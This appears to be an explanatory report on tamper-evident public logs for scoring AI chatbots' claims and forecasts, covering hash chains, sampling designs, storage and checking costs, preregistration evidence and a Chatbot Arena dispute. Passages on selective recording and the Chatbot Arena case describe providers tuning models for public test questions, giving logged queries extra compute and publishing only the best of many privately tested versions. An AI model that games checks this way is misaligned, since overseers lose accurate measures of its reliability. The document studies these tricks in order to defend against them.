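# Tamper-evident public logs of AI systems' claims and predictions

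## What a public log of AI claims is

A tamper-evident public log of AI claims is a proposed record of an AI system's claims and predictions. The company that runs the system would publish the entries in a form that lets outsiders detect any later change, and someone would eventually check and score them. The idea borrows from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. It also draws on preregistration, in which scientists publish their hypotheses and analysis plans before the results come in, and on platforms that score human forecasters.

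Suppose that on 10 March a user asks a chatbot whether the central bank will cut interest rates by 30 June, and the chatbot puts the chance at 70%. The company that runs the chatbot, the *provider*, has software that picks the forecast out of the conversation, removes anything about the user, and writes an *entry*. The entry records the question, the probability, the deadline, the time of the answer and the version of the model. It also has to define what counts as a cut, for example "The bank announces a lower policy rate on or before 30 June". "Rates fall" would be too vague, because mortgage rates can fall while the bank does nothing.

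On 1 July, someone checks the bank's announcements and decides whether the event happened, a step called *resolution*. The Brier score, a common score for forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the bank cut rates, the entry scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. If it didn't, the entry scores (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a system that always answered 50% would score 0.25 every time.

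A reader can't learn much about the chatbot from either result. Even when 70% is the right forecast, there will be no cut three times in ten, and the score over many such forecasts will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A reader learns more from a few hundred entries, by checking whether events the chatbot gave about a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called *calibration*.

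The log would hold *predictions*, which are statements about something not yet known, such as the 70% answer. It would also hold *claims*, which anyone can check against evidence available now, such as "The bank last cut rates in September."

Suppose the bank held rates and the provider wanted to change its logged forecast from 70% to 30%. Two standard tools help outsiders detect such a change. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from data; changing the 7 to a 3 produces a completely different fingerprint. A *digital signature* is a value that the provider computes from the entry with a secret key and that anyone can verify with a matching public key, so the provider cannot later disown what it signed. If each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, editing one entry invalidates every hash from that point on. A provider that controls the whole file could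 recompute all those hashes, so outsiders need to hold a copy of a recent one. The log is then *tamper-evident*, which means outsiders can detect any later change or deletion, though nothing physically prevents one. A log that accepts new entries and allows no changes to old ones is *append-only*.

### Four properties of an accountable log

A log can mislead even if nobody has tampered with it. Cryptography only fixes the entries in time. For the log to be accountable, it must also have no missing entries, someone must judge each entry fairly, and the scores must be meaningful.

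A chain of hashes exposes the removal of an entry, but it can't reveal an answer that was never logged. A provider could log the 200 forecasts it liked, leave out the other 800, and still pass every mathematical check. Judging the logged claims fairly depends on people and procedure. Few people will dispute the outcome on 30 June, because the central bank publishes its decisions, but many will dispute whether energy prices caused most of last year's inflation. Easy predictions can also earn a good score. Ten thousand correct predictions that the bank will not triple its rate next week, each made at 99%, would earn a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0001 but show nothing about how well the chatbot understands monetary policy.

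*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two fields overlap, lists a common misconception that recording a model's outputs on a blockchain (an append-only ledger shared by many computers) makes the model trustworthy. Such a record shows what text was recorded and when, but it does not prove that the named model produced the text. Identifying the model, even by a hash of its weights (its internal numbers), is not evidence that it deserves trust.

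### Who would use it

A person choosing between chatbots wants a short answer about how often the current version of each has been right about their subject, such as medicine, but few will check. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals for AI tools that help people work out what to trust, acknowledges that few people would look at its planned rankings of AI systems and aims them at journalists and others whom the public follows.

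Researchers need the raw entries in bulk, including those that proved wrong, each with the exact question and model version. The version alone may not be enough. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) advises researchers to archive complete inputs and outputs, because a commercial model's behaviour can change while its version name stays the same.

Regulators most need a complete log and some legal power to inspect the records behind the published file. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging from providers of high-risk systems. This logging is meant to let regulators verify that a system operated as intended, not to show the public whether it was right.

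A court has to examine the particular answer an AI system gave one person on one day, so the system's average accuracy is of little use to it. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards a product that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. The bank's investigators have to establish which version of the model was live, what instructions and settings it had, and who had approved it. Knowing that the assistant answers, say, 94% of mortgage questions correctly would help neither the bank nor the customer.

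### Forethought's reliability tracking

The proposal nearest in spirit to a scored log concerns people. Among its sketches Forethought describes "reliability tracking", a browser tool that would show the track record of a politician, pundit or company beside what they say. It works in four steps:

1. Compile a database of the speaker's past public statements.
2. Sample specific statements, timestamp them, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises.
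3. Have language models score them: factual claims against primary sources, predictions against what happened, promises by whether the speaker kept them in reasonable time.
4. Combine the scores into a rating for each type of statement, and let readers open up the method behind it.

Vague statements are hard to score, and Forethought's best guess is to take a weighted average over plausible readings. Suppose a minister says that rates will come down "soon", and they come down in the fifth month. If "soon" means within three months with weight 0.4, within six months with weight 0.4 and within a year with weight 0.2, the statement is true on the last two readings and scores 0.6. This is workable, but somebody has to choose the weights, and a speaker who expects to be wrong scores better by staying vague than by naming a date.

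For disputed claims, Forethought suggests either letting readers pick the sources they trust or marking the claim as controversial. The first option gives readers different scores for the same speaker, which may suit a browser tool but would not suit a regulator. The second sets aside some of the claims that people most want checked. Forethought also suggests countering gaming with extra measures that track who says interesting things and who deletes old statements. It estimates that assessing one person would cost between cents and hundreds of dollars, and expects the harder obstacles to be social: getting people to care, earning their trust, and avoiding lawsuits from those with bad ratings.

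A small site already keeps a similar log by hand. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known people's predictions about AI. As of early September, it had settled five of its eleven predictions, and one of those five was correct. The site aims to log the loudest predictions, so the 20% success rate probably reflects how loud predictions fare more than how well these people predict in general.

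Much of this changes when the speaker is an AI system. Outsiders can collect a pundit's statements themselves, but a chatbot's answers are mostly in private conversations, so the provider has to compile the database, even though it has the most to lose from a bad score. A pundit's column is the same for every reader, while a chatbot may say 70% to one user and 55% to another who worded the question differently, and it isn't obvious which of these is its forecast. The provider can also replace the model overnight without changing its name.

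However, testers can examine a chatbot in ways that a politician would not accept. Forethought sketches such tests separately, under the name "epistemic virtue evals". Testers would change only the company or ideology in a question and see whether the answer shifts. They would also vary the user's apparent opinions to catch flattery. They would score stated probabilities with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving its actual probability estimate. In a "pedantic mode" test, they would extract every claim that a careful reader could attribute to the model and check each against sources. These tests measure how a system behaves on questions that testers chose, whereas a log would cover the answers that people actually received.

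### The nearest existing records

Private audit trails are the closest to a public log in their engineering. Ojewale and colleagues propose a ledger of events in a model's life, including training runs, evaluations, deployments and settings changes, along with each approval or waiver and the person responsible for it. Their open-source Python library writes every event as a line in an append-only file and hashes it together with the previous line's hash. A checking program replays the chain and reports the first mismatch. For live systems, the library can also record hashes of each request and response and, optionally, a short preview of the text. An auditor with this file could work out which version of a model a customer was talking to in May. The design does not cover whether that version told the customer the truth, and it gives the public no role. Ojewale and colleagues promise completeness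 only "relative to the stored log". *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a similar but narrower tool for recording an AI system's policy decisions, and classes it as local evidence, with no public service or outside witnesses.

Benchmark leaderboards include scores, which audit trails lack. ForecastBench, whose results Epoch AI charts, regularly asks AI models new questions about future events and scores their answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls the basic procedure (ask about unresolved questions, wait, then score) the gold standard, but warns that good benchmark results may not carry over to real forecasting, partly because developers can tune for the benchmark. Leaderboards also cover only the benchmark's own questions, so they don't record what an AI product told a user about their mortgage, for example.

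Grok, a chatbot developed by the company xAI, is unusual among deployed assistants because many of its replies are public. Users of the social network X tag it under a post, often with "is this true?", and its reply appears in the thread for anyone to read. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 such exchanges from March to May 2025 in *Asking Grok*. Requests to verify something made up 17.8% of them, and the replies typically reached small audiences. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025 in *@Grok Is This True?*.

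Outsiders can score an AI system's public replies, but the scores are shaky. On a sample of 100 posts in *@Grok Is This True?*, the Grok bot agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's programming interface did better than the public bot. If that difference holds up, it is a good argument for logging public replies, since outside testers usually work through such interfaces. But *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites different figures from the same team, which nearly close the gap between Grok and humans: 57.9% for the Grok-3 model on 188 posts, against 59.3% among three hired professionals. Paid fact-checkers looking at the same post still disagree about four times in ten, which makes it hard to resolve log entries fairly.

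The replies also make a poor archive. Wack and Warren drew a sample of 47,899 verification requests from January and February 2026 and recovered Grok's reply to 75.3% of them. By August, 11.5% of the posts that users had asked about were no longer available. Some replies are missing because of gaps in the collection, and Wack and Warren warn that a missing reply does not establish that Grok failed to answer. An outsider therefore can't tell a deleted answer from one that never existed, a problem that an append-only log would fix. The answers are also thin, since only 30.4% named a source or gave a link.

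Outsiders made this stream readable. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) introduced a public dashboard of the posts that draw the most fact-checking requests. It shows Grok's median reply to each post but does not grade the replies.

X does publish full data for another kind of AI statement, the corrections that automated accounts write for Community Notes, its crowd-sourced fact-checking programme. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found 31,464 of them over seven months. Volunteers rate these notes for helpfulness, which overlaps with truth but isn't the same. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes. These made up 88.8% of the notes that reached a verdict, so only about one in five AI notes can have reached one. A log that depends on volunteers to resolve its entries could develop a similar backlog.

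### Providers that score themselves

In December 2026, four general searches in English (two of the web, one of news and one of research preprints) found no provider of a major AI assistant that publishes a scored log of the assistant's claims. They did not cover AI companies' own websites or system cards (the documents that accompany new models), so such a log may exist.

Weather forecasting has something close to a public log of AI claims. ECMWF, the European weather centre, put an AI forecasting system into operation in February 2025 and releases its global forecasts free in real time. ECMWF's *Scores of forecasts of upper-air parameters by AIFS* compares the system's accuracy with that of the centre's established model. This is easy to do for weather because forecasts come out on a fixed schedule, which leaves little room to publish only the good ones, and measurements show what happened.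 A chatbot's provider has neither a fixed schedule nor such measurements to check claims against.

Other examples are small. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report by the system's developers, reports a modest real-time track record for a specialised forecasting system. NeuPortal's newsletter, *The Forecast Experiment*, advertises AI forecasts that it timestamps on the Bitcoin blockchain before the event and scores against prediction markets.

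The most instructive attempt is by World Monitor, a service that uses AI to forecast geopolitical and economic events. *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, by its founder, Habib (2026), describes a ledger that stores each forecast with its probability and its test for resolution. Forecasts are never edited once stored. In July 2026 the ledger held 124 resolved entries. The service had voided 92 of them, mostly because the tests were too vague to apply, which left 32 with a score. Their average Brier score was 0.202, a little better than answering 50% to everything. Some of that accuracy may come from prediction markets, since World Monitor blends its probability with the market price whenever it can match a forecast to a market.

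World Monitor withdrew the figures in October after an audit found that the scorer had counted some forecasts more than once, scored some using a later probability than the one first published, and recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decide them. A tamper-evident log would have let outsiders catch the changed probabilities and, with some work, the double counting. It would not have helped with the unread data or the 92 entries that nobody could score.

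## Choosing what to record and what it costs

World Monitor could have saved most of its voided entries by writing clearer tests at the start. A provider planning a log must also decide in advance which answers to cover, how much of each to store, and how much checking to pay for.

### Which answers to cover

Forecasting products are the easiest to cover because they make few statements, and each should already come with a probability, a deadline and a test. Public posts are nearly as easy because anyone can read them. The fact-checking requests that Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted on X come to roughly 7,000 a day. If each reply held five claims and checking a claim cost one cent, checking them all would cost about $350 a day.

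Search answers are far more numerous. OpenAI says ChatGPT now handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026), but the company has not explained the comparison. These answers often name their sources, so a checker can start with those.

OpenAI also says that people increasingly ask ChatGPT about health and finance. Wrong answers can do the most harm here, so there is a strong case for logging answers on these topics. But these conversations contain the most private details, and the worst errors may be too rare to appear in a small sample.

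A provider that logs answers only for some uses needs a rule for deciding which answers to log. If the rule is "medical advice", the provider has to judge what qualifies, and it could decide that an embarrassing answer doesn't count. A rule such as "every answer for which the model searched the web" leaves less room for this, because the software either ran a search or didn't.

### What to store

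The provider could store the full text of an answer, the claims that software extracts from it, or only a hash.

Full text preserves a claim's exact wording, which can decide the verdict. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025), which describes an automated fact-checking system, gives an example from a standard collection of fact-checked claims. The collection labels "Joe Biden wants to ban fracking" as refuted, but labels a claim from four days earlier, "Joe Biden said he wants to ban fracking in the US", as having conflicting evidence, because Biden had said different things at different times. Software that shortened the second claim to the first would have changed the verdict.

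Extracted claims take less space than full text, and the provider can more easily strip them of personal details. However, a model has to read every message to find the claims. At an assumed hundredth of a cent per message, extracting claims from 2.5 billion messages a day would cost $250,000 daily. It is much cheaper to store the text and extract claims only from the answers that someone will check.

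A hash takes 32 bytes however long the answer is. It reveals nothing about the text as long as the provider mixes in a secret random number, which stops anyone from working out short answers by guessing. But nobody can tell from the hash alone whether the answer is true, so someone has to keep the text and produce it later.

Whichever form the provider publishes, the full record behind an entry needs:

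- the exact answer, with enough of the question to make sense of it
- the time of the answer
- the model version, the provider's instructions to the model, and whether it searched the web
- any sources the answer cited
- the topic
- for a prediction, the probability, the deadline and the test for resolution

Checkers need to know when a claim was made because a claim that is true in March may be false by July. They may also need the time of the claim to limit which evidence they use. Putta and colleagues let their system search only for documents older than the claim, so that it couldn't find later news coverage or the professional fact-check itself.

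People who check claims also need context. *DeepFact* (2026), a project that checks claims in AI-written research reports, keeps each claim's exact sentence, the report it came from, the verdict and the reasons for it. When someone offers better evidence, the project revises the verdict and keeps the earlier version. An append-only log could do this by adding each new verdict as a separate entry that points to the claim.

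### Three designs

In the simplest design, the provider publishes the full text of every answer, with all its fields. Anyone can then check any answer, including one that a random sample would have missed, and a journalist who hears about a false statement can look it up. For a general chatbot, this would mean publishing people's private conversations, which rules the design out even if it costs little.

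In a hash-and-sample design, the provider publishes a hash of every answer and keeps the text private. Later it reveals the text behind a random sample of the hashes, and outsiders check that each text matches its hash. The provider must not be able to predict or influence which entries are selected. If 10,000 of one day's 2.5 billion answers are selected, any one answer has a 1 in 250,000 chance of becoming public. The provider can also publish the time, model version and topic beside each hash, so that outsiders can sample only medical answers, for example.

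In the fixed-question design, the provider regularly puts the same public set of questions to its chatbot and logs the answers. This involves no users, so it raises no privacy problem. Every provider uses the same questions, so their answers can be compared fairly. A sudden change in the answers can show that a provider has changed a model but kept its name. The tests that Forethought sketches for AI systems are close to this design.

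A provider can tune its model for fixed questions, just as it can for benchmarks. It can also give them more computing time than ordinary users' questions get. Forethought suggests sometimes changing the evaluation methods to make this harder. Replacing some of the questions each month would also help, but it would make scores harder to compare from month to month.

### The cost of storage

PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* reports that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day as of July 2025. The number is probably higher now, because ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Neither figure comes with a new daily total, so the estimates here use 2.5 billion. If the true number is twice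 as high, the storage figures double.

Storing a 32-byte hash of each of 2.5 billion daily answers takes 80 GB a day, or about 29 TB a year. Assuming an average answer is one kilobyte of text, or perhaps 170 words, storing the full text takes 2.5 TB a day, or about 910 TB a year.

The public logs of website certificates give some idea of what this would cost. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, runs several. Each six-month section of its older logs held 7 to 10 TB, and its yearly cloud costs were "approaching seven figures" (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). A year of ChatGPT hashes would therefore take about one and a half to two times as much space as a year of those certificates.

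Aas mainly blames the expense on keeping the data in a relational database, which needs large servers to answer readers' requests. MerkleMap, which keeps its own database of certificates and opposes the newer log design, disputes the figure in *Static Certificate Transparency*. It calculates that storing 20 TB costs $27,600 a year at Amazon's listed price, and that the whole database shouldn't cost more than $200,000. The two sides' figures cover partly different costs, since the listed storage price leaves out the servers. At Amazon's listed price, storing a year's worth of ChatGPT hashes would cost about $40,000 a year, and storing a year's worth of text would cost about $1.3 million a year.

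Newer certificate logs serve plain files and cost much less. In *The Tuscolo Static CT log*, Valsorda (2025) puts the total cost of one at £7,760 ($10,350) a year, including its share of the hardware. In *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, McPherrin repeats the estimate of about $10,000 but warns that Let's Encrypt's new logs may cost more. Valsorda (2026) reports in *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* that by April 2026 the Tuscolo log was using two processor cores, 300 MB of memory and 260 GiB of storage.

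A log for ChatGPT would need more capacity than Tuscolo has. A year of hashes would fill Tuscolo's storage about 100 times over, and the answers would arrive at an average of 29,000 a second. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* (2025) describes a load test in which Sunlight, the software behind Tuscolo, handled up to 5,000 certificates a second. At that rate, the provider would need at least six such logs side by side, and more for busy hours. Together they would probably still cost less than a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

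Each reader adds to the bandwidth a log uses, and full text takes much more than hashes. Someone who downloads every hash as it appears needs about 7 megabits per second, which many homes have. Downloading the full text takes about 230 megabits per second, so a single reader would use nearly as much as the 250 that Tuscolo uses in total.

### The cost of checking

Suppose that each message contains five claims and that each claim costs one cent to check. Checking every claim would then cost 2.5 billion messages × 5 claims × $0.01 = $125 million a day, or about $46 billion a year. One day of checking would cost about 100 times as much as storing a year's worth of text for a year.

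The estimate of five claims per message could be too low or too high. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, found about seven claims per paragraph, so a long research answer might contain dozens. An answer to a request to fix code might contain none.

A random sample is far cheaper. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen claims is correct, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A sample of 10,000 claims costs $100 and, if 95% are correct, has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. The margin doesn't depend on the total number of messages, so $100 buys the same precision for ChatGPT as for a chatbot with a thousandth of its traffic.

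The margin covers only random sampling error. It is correct only if the checker makes no mistakes and each claim comes from a different answer. Putta and colleagues' system gave the right verdict on 76.4% of test claims. If five claims come from each of 2,000 answers, and errors tend to occur together in the same answer, the margin will be wider.

Measuring small differences or narrow topics takes bigger samples. With 10,000 claims from each of two chatbots, the margin of error on their difference is about 0.6 points, so a reader couldn't tell 95.0% from 95.5%. Splitting one such sample evenly across 50 topics leaves 200 claims per topic, with a margin of about 3 points. Checking 10,000 claims in every topic would cost $5,000 and reduce each topic's margin to 0.4 points.

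Published prices suggest that one cent is reasonable for an ordinary claim. Putta and colleagues report about $1 per 100 claims for their system, which runs on a small model, and $3 per 100 for GPT-4o with web search. Forethought assumes that each claim takes thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and that a meaningful track record needs between hundreds and tens of thousands of claims. Forethought also estimates that a related task, writing a note that adds context to a post on X, costs one to ten cents.

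The table applies some of these prices to a sample of 10,000 claims, a search for rare errors using 3 million claims, and all 12.5 billion claims that ChatGPT would make in a day.

| Method of checking | Price per claim | 10,000 claims | 3 million claims | Every claim in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DEER*: cited sources only, in groups | $0.00095 | $9.50 | $2,850 | $12 million |
| Putta and colleagues: small model | $0.01 | $100 | $30,000 | $125 million |
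| Putta and colleagues: GPT-4o with web search | $0.03 | $300 | $90,000 | $375 million |
| *DeepFact*: hard claims, in groups of ten | $0.21 | $2,100 | $630,000 | $2.6 billion |
| *DeepFact*: hard claims, one at a time | $1.16 | $11,600 | $3.5 million | $14.5 billion |

*DEER*'s method is cheap because it checks each claim only against the sources that the report cites. It checks claims that share a source in one batch and gives the model only the relevant passages. Without these two steps, the cost rises from $0.95 to $12.84 per 1,000 claims. This kind of check suits search answers, but it establishes only that the source supports the claim, so a claim that repeats a source's error still passes.

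*DeepFact*'s claims come from long research reports, and its checker runs several searches and asks follow-up questions about each document it finds. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), a system for checking claims about images, costs 1.3 cents per claim for the model and 0.3 cents for an image search. Collecting the web pages can add as much as 5 cents per image, though free software can also do this.

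Checkers can also save money by using an expensive model only where they need it. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a small model first compares each claim with the source. If its confidence that the source supports the claim is above 99%, the check ends there. A larger model judges the remaining claims.

Human experts cost much more than any of this. *DeepFact* used over 400 hours of expert time to build a set of 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across four rounds of checking. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is about $21 per claim, or about $210,000 for a sample of 10,000.

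### Rare errors

Average accuracy can hide a rare but dangerous mistake. An error that occurs once in 100,000 claims would occur 125,000 times a day at ChatGPT's scale. A sample of 10,000 claims would probably contain no examples of it.

If an error occurs once in 100,000 claims, checkers would have to go through 3 million claims to find about 30 cases, which would cost $30,000 at one cent per check. Thirty cases are enough for a rough estimate of the rate, since the count would usually vary by chance only between 20 and 41. Showing that an error is rarer than some limit costs less. If 300,000 checks, costing $3,000, turn up no cases, one can be 95% confident that the error occurs less than once in 100,000 claims.

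These sums leave out the cost of false alarms. If an automated checker wrongly flagged 1% of good claims, then among 3 million claims it would raise about 30,000 false alarms alongside the 30 real cases, and someone would have to review them all. At *DeepFact*'s pace of 25 minutes per claim, that would take about 12,700 hours and cost around $635,000, some 20 times as much as the automated checks. Many false alarms would take less time than a hard research claim, but the human review could still easily cost more than the automated checks. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation-checking tools, similarly concludes that checking with language models is worthwhile mainly where errors are common or where people review the results.

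An error is much easier to find if checkers know which topic it affects. Suppose it occurs only in answers about drug doses, which make up 1% of all claims, and affects one in 1,000 of those. Checking 30,000 of them would find about 30 cases for $300, with about 300 false alarms. This is a good reason to leave the topic of each hashed answer readable. But readable topics also give the provider a reason to mislabel answers, so outsiders would need to check some of the labels too.

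### Falling prices

Most of the prices above are for 2025 models, and prices have fallen since. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

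If the whole cost of checking fell 13-fold in a year, checking every claim would still cost about $10 million a day. The cost is unlikely to fall that fast, because much of it doesn't go to models. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of checking AI-written misinformation. Each article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, of which 11.46 cents went on web searches. If the model became 13 times cheaper and search fees stayed the same, checking an article would still cost about 12 cents, a saving of only a third. Expert reviewers won't become 13 times cheaper either.

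### Matching the design to the purpose

Recording everything is cheap enough that cost is not a good reason to record less. No one can check everything a large chatbot says, so the choice of design depends mostly on what people want to learn from the checks they can do.

For forecasting products and public posts, the provider should publish everything. There are few enough entries to check them all, and the text is already public or can be made public.

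For private conversations with a general assistant, hash-and-sample is the only one of the three designs that measures how often the answers people receive are right. It is also the most useful of the three in court, because a customer could later show that an answer matches a hash in the log, as long as the customer or the provider kept the exact text and the random number mixed into the hash. A regulator worried about medical errors could use the same log, but would need larger samples of medical answers and a budget for human reviewers.

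Fixed questions suit people who want to compare chatbots and researchers who want to notice when a model changes. They are also the cheapest to run. At one cent per claim, checking the answers to a thousand questions, with five claims in each answer, would cost $50, or about $18,000 a year if the provider asked the questions every day.

A provider could easily run fixed questions and hash-and-sample together and compare the scores. If a chatbot got 97% of claims right on the public questions and 90% right in a random sample of real answers, the real questions might be harder. But if the gap widened with each new version while users kept asking much the same things, the provider would probably be tuning its models for the public questions.

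## Preventing selective recording

A random sample from the log can show how often a chatbot is right, but only if the log holds every answer it should. Scientists have a similar problem with unreported studies, and preregistration is their main remedy.

### The problems behind preregistration

Suppose a company runs 20 trials of a drug that does nothing. Researchers usually call a result *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time, so one of the 20 trials may well look like a success. If the company publishes only that trial, doctors will think the drug works.

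Researchers can also report selectively within a single trial. They might measure heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and 17 other outcomes, find that only one improved, and write the paper as if they had set out to test that one.

Preregistration addresses both problems. Researchers enter their plan in a dated public register in advance and name a *primary outcome*, the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. Readers can then see if the results never appear, and can compare the outcome a paper features with the one in the plan.

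### Did registration change the results?

The best-known evidence comes from trials of heart disease treatments. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large drug and supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later teams, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their trials before publishing.

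This before-and-after comparison can't show that registration caused the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Ordinary heart care was improving, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the register, so their teams can't have registered them before starting.

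A better clue is that 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to choose their main result afterwards, almost half of the trials might have reported a success. The later teams therefore had the opportunity to switch outcomes, but this doesn't show that the earlier teams did so.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared psychology's *registered reports* with ordinary, unregistered papers from the same period. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Registration may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups were not matched by topic and a registered report involves much more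 than registration.

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) paired 193 preregistered studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 unregistered studies on related topics from the same years. It did not find fewer positive results among the preregistered studies.

The newest comparisons are also mixed. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of preregistered sports science studies with a hypothesis fully supported it, compared with 56% of those that weren't preregistered. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (2026) found significant effects in 81% of preregistered studies and 97% of the rest, but only 26 of its 515 studies were preregistered.

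Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, report a much larger gap in parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities. Their registry reviews each plan, usually demands revisions, and doesn't let researchers withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Only 16% of the hypotheses in its confirmatory studies (those meant to test a hypothesis rather than explore) reached significance, against 46.6% in unregistered studies from the same journals. If psychic abilities don't exist, about 5% should reach significance in honest, well-run studies, so even the registered studies probably have other flaws. Watt helped found the registry, and only 38 of its 53 confirmatory studies had posted results.

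In all these comparisons, the researchers chose whether to register, and those who did may have been more careful or tested riskier ideas. Still, the biggest gaps appear where someone reviews the plan. Wiseman and Watt suggest that registration works only with a good deal of scrutiny and openness. An append-only log would stop a provider from withdrawing an entry, but nobody would have reviewed the entry.

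### Broken plans and missing results

Researchers often depart from their registered plans without saying so. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that broke reporting guidelines the journals endorsed. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them.

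Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals published none. Checking one trial took one to seven hours, which helps explain why few readers do it.

Psychology has the same problem. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) found undisclosed deviations in 24 of 27 preregistered studies. They had excluded 11 of the original 38 plans because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details. Of the 134 preregistered sports science papers with a hypothesis, 93 had registered a different hypothesis or none at all.

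Not all of these changes are attempts to mislead, and carelessness may explain many of them. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting papers. More than half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, and more than half added one, but there was not enough evidence to conclude that the added hypotheses were more often significant.

Many trial results never appear. US law requires the sponsors of certain trials to post results within a year of completion. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under this rule had no results in the official register, and in March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Late results are also common. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to newly approved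 drugs and found that, on average, results took longer to post than the law allows.

A legal duty still seems to help. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) found that 46% of 1,091 trials had posted summary results in the register, and cites 77% for trials that the law covers. The regulator sometimes goes beyond reminders. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that it sent its latest formal letters to two companies in October.

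Outsiders can count the missing results because each clinical trial enters the register before its results are due. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* uses the register to list overdue trials and rank their sponsors. Similarly, a log of AI answers needs some public trace of each answer that exists before the provider has a reason to hide it.

### Misleading readers with an unaltered log

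A provider could mislead readers in at least four ways without changing a single entry:

- It could omit entries, either by never logging an answer or by failing to produce the text behind a hash.
- It could run many versions of a model, or score one version on many topics, and advertise the best result.
- It could log only vague claims, which nobody can prove wrong, or easy ones.
- It could give logged questions special treatment, such as a stronger model or more computing time.

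The second trick works even with a complete log. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time on every topic, and checkers score 200 claims on each of 50 topics. By luck alone, its best topic will probably score about 94% or 95%. The provider could then advertise that topic, much as a researcher might feature the one outcome that improved.

The defence is to preregister the scoring. Before the period begins, the provider would publish which entries will count, how checkers will score them, and which single figure will be the headline. The plan should also require the provider to report how many entries nobody could score. Otherwise readers could miss a problem like the one at World Monitor, which had to void most of its resolved forecasts.

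### The Chatbot Arena dispute

A provider can already gain an advantage in AI rankings by testing many versions of a model. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Chatbot Arena turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on about two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some companies could privately test unreleased versions of their models and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

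The best of many scores tends to be too high, because luck usually contributes to it. To see how much luck matters, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. At that level of error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above its true level on average.

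They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. That gap may reflect a real difference in quality as well as luck.
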